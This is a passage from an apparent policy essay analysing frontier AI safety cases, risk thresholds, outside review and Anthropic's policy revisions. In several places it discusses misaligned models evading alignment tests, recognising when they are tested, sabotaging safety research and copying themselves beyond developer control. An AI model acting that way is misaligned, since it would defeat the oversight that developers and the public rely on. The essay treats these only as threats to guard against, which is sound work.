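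Combining evidence this way is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned before testing, that an aligned model always passes four checks, and that a misaligned one passes each check a third of the time. A misaligned model would pass all four about 1.2% of the time (1/81), so a model that passes all four has about a 1.2% chance of being misaligned.

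The result changes if something could defeat all four checks at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide from every check. A misaligned model would then pass all four about 11% of the time, and the chance that a model that passes all four is misaligned would be 10%, roughly eight times the earlier figure. Adding a fifth and sixth check that the same model could fool would hardly reduce that chance, so better evidence for Claim 1 would probably strengthen Anthropic's case more than further tests of the same kind.

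Anthropic's verbal likelihoods are also compatible with very different estimates. In the middle row of the table, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which puts the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe at up to 0.3%. Another might read the same words as 10% and 50%, which raises the estimate to 5%.

### The case against the conclusion

Anthropic also describes four ways its argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Two of these are direct objections to how Anthropic interprets clean results.

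Before anything goes wrong, people writing a safety case have to look for the best reasons to think their assumptions are false. In GQM+Strategies, people list their assumptions when they build a grid, but they don't have to write down those reasons.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well notice gaps in an argument that its authors missed. But if Claim 1 were false, a misaligned model could approve a bad argument, so a model's approval can't count as independent support for the conclusion.

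Outside reviewers are better placed to object. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and says the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

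METR accepted Anthropic's verdict that the risk is low but questioned the report's methodology (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). METR did the same in its March review of the sabotage report and its May review of the section on automated research.

A reviewer can consistently find fault with an argument and still accept its conclusion that a risk is low, if the reviewer has other grounds for it. METR did in May, when it relied partly on its own tests. But a reader who wants to know why the risk is low then needs those other grounds, because the published argument doesn't establish it. And if reviewers accept the conclusion each time they find fault with the argument, the conclusion may depend less on the argument than a reader would expect from its length.

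A reviewer who has only the report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but can't discover what Anthropic left out. In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report without knowing that its biological filters were off on its contractor platforms. Even a careful reader of that report could hardly have discovered this. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, so Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

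There is also a more basic objection to relying on safety cases now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

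Cotra would rather have outside investigators propose hypotheses about risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Scientists who don't work for AI companies could then form their own views and judge whether the investigators did a good job. Publishing the evidence would also help companies learn from one another, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.

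This is a good argument against treating a safety case as a certificate, but a weaker one against writing safety cases at all. Anthropic's eight claims give investigators somewhere to start. Given how Anthropic's argument is structured, someone with a few months and access to the models would do well to begin with Claim 1.

Claim 7 is harder to investigate, because it concerns dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic considers eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and models that copy themselves outside the company's control. It can show that it thought carefully about each pathway, but not that the list is complete. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

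### From a tolerated risk to a pair of thresholds

A framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), which Stelling and colleagues based their grading on, is more numerical. A developer first states its risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how dangerous a model is, and key control indicators, which are measurable signs of how well the safeguards work.

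The developer sets the thresholds for these indicators in pairs. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own. The developer has to justify each pair with a model of how the harm would occur, showing that the remaining risk stays below the tolerance. If it can't meet a control threshold, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

In an example with invented figures, a developer will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model's help leads to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Its risk indicator is the rise in novices' success on a harmless laboratory task when they have the unfiltered model. Its control indicator is the share of capable groups that get past the safeguards.

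The developer needs two assumptions to connect these. One is that 20 groups a year will seriously try to use the model to make a weapon. The other is that each percentage point of improvement on the laboratory task adds 1 in 10,000 to a group's chance of carrying out an attack. If the model raises novices' success by 5 points, each group's chance rises by 5 in 10,000, and 20 groups together create a yearly risk of about 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The safeguards must therefore stop 99 groups out of 100 to bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000.

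| Rise in novices' success | Yearly risk without safeguards | Groups that may get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 1 in 10,000 | All of them; no safeguards needed |
| 1 point | 20 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 20 |
| 5 points | 100 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 100 |
| 20 points | 400 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 400 |

In GQM+Strategies, the magnitude field of the top goal can state a tolerated risk, but the method doesn't require the lower targets to be derived from it, whereas Campos and colleagues' chain does. The limit of 1 group in 100 follows from the tolerance and the two assumptions, so anyone who thinks the limit is too lax has to dispute one of those figures.

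The example also shows how hard these thresholds are to check. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent expert teams would have to attack the developer's safeguards and all fail before it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would get through. With a twofold safety margin, it would need 600 teams.

The top row is even harder to test. If 2% of novices succeed without the model, a trial would need more than a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.05 percentage points. No developer could run that trial, so none could show that its model was safe enough to release without safeguards. Developers would have to add safeguards without waiting for a clear result, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025. The exact figures depend on the invented inputs, but the same problem arises whenever a company tolerates very little risk and has only coarse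 tests.

Critics can fairly object that the inputs are guesses. If the number of groups and the effect of each percentage point are both three times higher than assumed, the true risk could be nine times the tolerance even though the developer met every threshold. A figure such as 1 in 10,000 can give readers more confidence than these guesses justify.

Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and a company that does so decides how much danger other people should live with. The total risk may be larger than any one company's tolerance. If five developers each use up a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a risk of about 5 in 10,000. Stelling and colleagues answer part of this objection well by arguing that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards. Leaving the number out makes that choice harder to examine and still doesn't let the public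 make it.

The chain is better suited to misuse than to misalignment. A trial with novices gives at least a rough indicator of risk for weapons assistance, but it is much less clear what would indicate how likely a model is to act against its developer, especially if the model could influence the result. Stelling and colleagues found that, for loss-of-control risks, companies typically describe open research directions rather than finished safeguards, so control thresholds are also a problem. A safety case is more useful here because it can include evidence that nobody knows how to score numerically.

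### Who keeps the claims true

A safety case or a chain of thresholds can be complete without naming anyone who has to act if one of its claims stops being true. Campos and colleagues cover governance, including who decides and who checks, in a separate part of their framework. Companies have been slow to adopt that part. In Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

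A GQM+Strategies grid records who is responsible for each goal and which other goals depend on it. This matters when safety work competes with other work for staff or money. If a company moved half its red-teamers to a product launch, a safety case written the month before would not reflect the change. A grid would show which goal had lost staff and which higher goals that goal supported, much as the automotive supplier's grid showed which goals a budget cut would harm.

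A grid offers no way to combine its results into a probability. If a developer meets nine of ten lower-level goals, its models are not 90% safe, because the tenth goal might cover the only safeguard that would keep an attacker from getting a weapon. Meeting all ten would not show that the risk was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100. Managers who see a page of goals marked as met could easily become more confident than the evidence justifies.

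A developer could combine the three approaches with few additions. The risk tolerance would go in the magnitude field of the top goal, and each important assumption would have its own short safety case, including the strongest reasons to doubt it. For Anthropic's argument, Claim 1 would go into the grid as an assumption beneath several goals. Someone would be responsible for testing it on each new model. Anthropic would agree beforehand on a result that would lead it to withdraw the claim and reconsider every goal that relied on it.

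## What changes when a developer sets, measures and revises its own goals?

Managers who use GQM+Strategies set their own goals, choose the metrics and decide when to change either. At ABC this is harmless. If the managers learn that 10% more profit was never realistic, they can lower the target to 7%, and this counts as learning under the method. A frontier developer that lowers a safety target may have learned something too, but its target was also a promise. Other people may have relied on it when they decided where to work or which laws to support, and they had no say in the change.

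### The February 2026 rewrite

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk to an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that pledge. The table shows the main changes, most of which GovAI identified by comparing the two versions.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
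|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short | No general promise |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Gone, with no explanation in the policy |
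| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future models | A public Roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades but does not treat as binding |
| Assessing risk | Reports tied to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models.

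Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it as correcting a design flaw. The old policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low, regardless of what a company could achieve. It implied that Anthropic would protect its model weights from state-backed thieves once the models reached certain abilities, which its leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without halting or nearly halting development, perhaps for years.

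A pause might not have worked as a warning either, because a company can stop being able to show that its models are safe long before anyone can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its biological safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted the measurements. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could force the company to pause, so they were under great pressure to find that no model had crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think they judged unreasonably, but wanted to remove the pressure. Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable target. Many departments had to cooperate to make the biological filters hard to bypass, and they did so largely because the company had publicly declared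 that goal.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to moderately favour it. They say Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and later used an escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will not provoke the same reaction if it reports a high risk and justifies going ahead anyway.

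Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the pledge, and doesn't argue that the company should have paused just because it had said it would. Mowshowitz objects that people relied on the pledge when making major decisions. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. One employee publicly rebuked a sceptic for failing to see how clear the conditions for pausing were. Anthropic benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because it reassured critics and made working there easier to justify. Even if Anthropic was right to break the pledge, it may deserve less trust when it makes another.

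Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which question to ask. Karnofsky wants people to judge whether the new goals are better than the old ones, and on that question the defence is persuasive. Mowshowitz asks whether an outsider can plan around a goal that its owner may replace, which remains a problem even if the new goals are better. GQM+Strategies has a phase for judging whether new goals are better, but no phase for checking whether outsiders can plan around them.

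The method could have helped earlier, though. The old pledge depended on the assumption that competitors or governments would adopt similar limits. Anthropic addressed the possibility that they wouldn't, but only in a footnote. In a grid, the assumption would have appeared directly beneath the pledge, where anyone considering a job at Anthropic could have seen it and asked what would happen if it proved false.

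Events since February give Karnofsky some support. Anthropic has raised two of its published risk estimates, disclosed that its filters had been off on contractor platforms, and declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much, but wrote after the August edition, "It turns out I was wrong." Still, nobody can know what Anthropic would have disclosed under the old policy. The pressure also hasn't disappeared, since in August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research while privately thinking it plausible that AI had done so.

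### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's earlier escape clause applied only when a competitor was less careful. Version 3.0 replaced it with three conditional commitments, which remain in version 3.4. OpenAI and Google also have clauses about competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Framework | Situation | Response |
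|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | A competitor passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
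| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their safety, and delays until it does |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its own, under conditions that include announcing it and staying more protective than the competitor |
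| Google, version 3.1 | Other public models have similar abilities | Google takes their abilities and safeguards into account when it judges how much risk its own release adds |

OpenAI's and Google's clauses let them do less when a competitor is careless. Anthropic's newer clauses can also require it to do more, which GovAI welcomes as support for a "race to the top". But Anthropic now promises less protection at the outset and adds to it if other developers do, whereas it used to promise more and could reduce it.

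The three situations do not include the one Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a strong competitor with worse safeguards is close behind. Anthropic has made no specific commitment for that case, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that it sometimes acts without being obliged to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He gave no number for "extended" or "significant", so he left the magnitude field empty, as the developers do in their own commitments.

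All these clauses require a company to measure its competitors, which it is badly placed to do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. This became a practical problem in November, when Anthropic declared its research threshold met. Whether it must now delay further work depends partly on whether it has "clear evidence" of a lead, and an outsider can't tell from the policy what would count. An evaluator with access to several companies could make a better comparison. METR, for example, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its page *About METR*. But METR would need each company's permission to use confidential information this way.

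### The same risk from five viewpoints

The viewpoint in a GQM measurement goal matters even more when outsiders are involved. People within one company can usually get the facts they need by asking, but for Anthropic's Risk Reports, what people can find out depends on who they are. The questions in the last column are a reconstruction.

| Viewpoint | What they can see | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
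| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full report and the internal criticism of it | Is the risk low enough to go ahead? |
| Employees | The full report for at least 200 of them; a lightly redacted one for others with regular clearance | Is the company doing what it promised? |
| Outside reviewer | Whatever the terms of the review allow | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |
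| Regulator | Published documents, and in the EU whatever the AI Office demands | Has the company broken the law? |
| Public | The redacted report and any published reviews | How much danger does the company expose us to? |

The public has the broadest question but the least evidence, a gap that outside review is meant to narrow. Under version 3.4, reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, redacted only where the law requires or to protect Anthropic's legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether any bear on a disagreement with Anthropic, so they can warn readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is. Reviewers must protect confidential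 information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

These are good terms, but Anthropic has to apply them only if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". Its own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, decide whether the redactions are significant. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust two useful powers, to demand an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Because Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November, its next Risk Report could be the first to require a full review. On the company's schedule, that report is due by mid-February 2027.

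METR's reviews so far have taken place under different terms. If Anthropic had used its veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, readers could not have known that the review existed. In November, METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This was an improvement, because readers who know that something was redacted can ask about it.

Outside evaluators' access has also improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot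 veto publication of their risk analyses. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face may have an interest in the matter, as it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point still holds, since a second team can check the first team's work only if it can repeat it.

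Full independence is hard to arrange in such a small field. METR is funded by donations, although developers give it free access to their models. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company, and that many of these employees know people in AI safety socially. An evaluator without these financial and social ties would be more independent, but it might know less about how these tests go wrong.

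Outside reviews may soon become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could meet it with either, although auditors and evaluators answer different questions.

An audit of a company's internal controls would mostly answer the employees' and regulators' questions. An auditor can confirm that a safety team exists, that it reviewed a model and that somebody signed the decision. Anthropic already promises an outside review of this kind about once a year, but it covers procedures, not outcomes, so the public would not learn from it how likely a catastrophe is. An auditor could have caught the contractor platforms by listing every place where people use the models and asking for proof of filtering at each one.

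### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is an argument against precise thresholds, and it also applies to the goals a developer sets for its own testing. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. Similarly, people who are judged by a number find ways to improve the number, some of which don't improve what it was supposed to track.

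Anthropic's first policy required the company to evaluate its models at least every three months, presumably because a company that tests often is likely to know what its models can do. But Anthropic found that the deadline led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. In an account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round missed the deadline by three days and that the extra time produced better evaluations.

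According to the same account, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic doesn't blame the deadline for this and thinks the risk that it badly underestimated its models was low. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months. That relieved the pressure, but the new target still covers only how often the company tests. A GQM user would have added a question about test quality and a matching metric, such as how much better the same model performs when an outside team tests it.

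Thresholds create a stronger incentive, because a score on the wrong side of one can delay a company by months. Suppose that a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more, that a model's true score is 62%, and that chance moves each run of the test up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run has about a 25% chance of scoring below 60%. If staff respond to each score of 60% or more by looking for flaws in the test, fixing them and running it again, they have about a 69% chance of getting a score below 60% within four runs. This process is biased even if every repair is justified and nobody lies, because staff check only the unwelcome results.

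Developers can reduce this bias by softening the consequences of crossing a threshold, as Karnofsky did. But a threshold with no consequences isn't worth measuring, so they also need to separate the people who decide what a score means from those who want to release the model.

### Release dates in the relations field

Such conflicts belong in the goal template's relations field, and meeting a product's release date is the most obvious goal that safety testing hinders. For the three commitments from OpenAI, Google and the EU Code, that field contained only supporting goals, such as stronger security. Google acknowledges a conflict when it refers to balancing safety with innovation, but it doesn't identify which goals conflict or which should take priority.

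Anthropic comes closest to filling in the field. It acknowledges in its policy that goals in the Roadmap can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from several parts of the company. Karnofsky's account of the biological filters describes some of these sacrifices. The filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers, who then ask for exemptions. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of the resulting decisions.

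A useful entry would be more specific. For the red-teaming goal, it might read: "Hinders the release date of the next model. If testers find a serious weakness in the last two weeks, the release waits until the weakness is fixed and retested." This wording is invented, and no developer's framework examined here contains anything like it. As a related remedy, GovAI suggests promising a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals. An outsider could check that promise even if the research failed, and the company could no longer quietly understaff or underfund a safety goal while keeping it on the public list.

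### A grid that outsiders could use

Anthropic already keeps part of the record that outsiders need. It publishes a dated list of the policy's versions, with reasons for most changes and, for several of them, a marked-up copy showing the differences. It also logs its own shortfalls. The record is thinnest for version 3.0, which changed the policy most. The list has no marked-up copy of that version, though a complete rewrite is hard to mark up. The changelog inside the policy has only two sentences on it, one of which directs readers to an explanation elsewhere.

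The date of a revision also needs context. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, the same month it activated the protections that the standard governs. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it feared was more likely to come from bypassed filters than from stolen weights. That may be right, but an outsider would still want to know whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

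An outsiders' grid would therefore record four things for every change in a goal: the old and new wording, the date, the fact or assumption that prompted the change, and the latest measurement under the old wording. That measurement would show whether the company was about to miss the goal. When statisticians revise a price index, they often calculate the old and new versions side by side for a time so that users can see the revision's effect. Anthropic tightened its definition of doubled progress in July 2026, five weeks before reporting on it. It could have published its August estimate under both definitions to show whether the revision made any difference.

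Karnofsky worries that people treat every loosened commitment as dishonourable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. A fuller record of changes could be used to condemn companies in this way, but it would also let critics judge each change on its merits. METR keeps such a record for its own work. It published both the original and updated versions of its May review of the February Risk Report, with an appendix explaining how they differed (METR, 2026).

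The developer also needs to set its rules for interpreting results before the results come in. Anthropic tried something like this in its first policy, which specified evaluations in advance, but abandoned it in October 2024 for good reasons. Tests written in advance may miss new dangers or raise alarms too early, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. These are reasons not to fix the rules for years, but a company could still fix them for a single round of tests. It would write down which tests it will run, which scores would count as crossing the threshold, when it may rerun a test and who decides if the results conflict.

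Publishing such a rule could help attackers or teach the next model what the testers want to see. Anthropic could avoid this by giving the rule to METR's team in its offices before the tests begin. Anthropic could still depart from the rule if the tests proved flawed, but METR could then report the departure and whether it changed the verdict, without disclosing any test questions.
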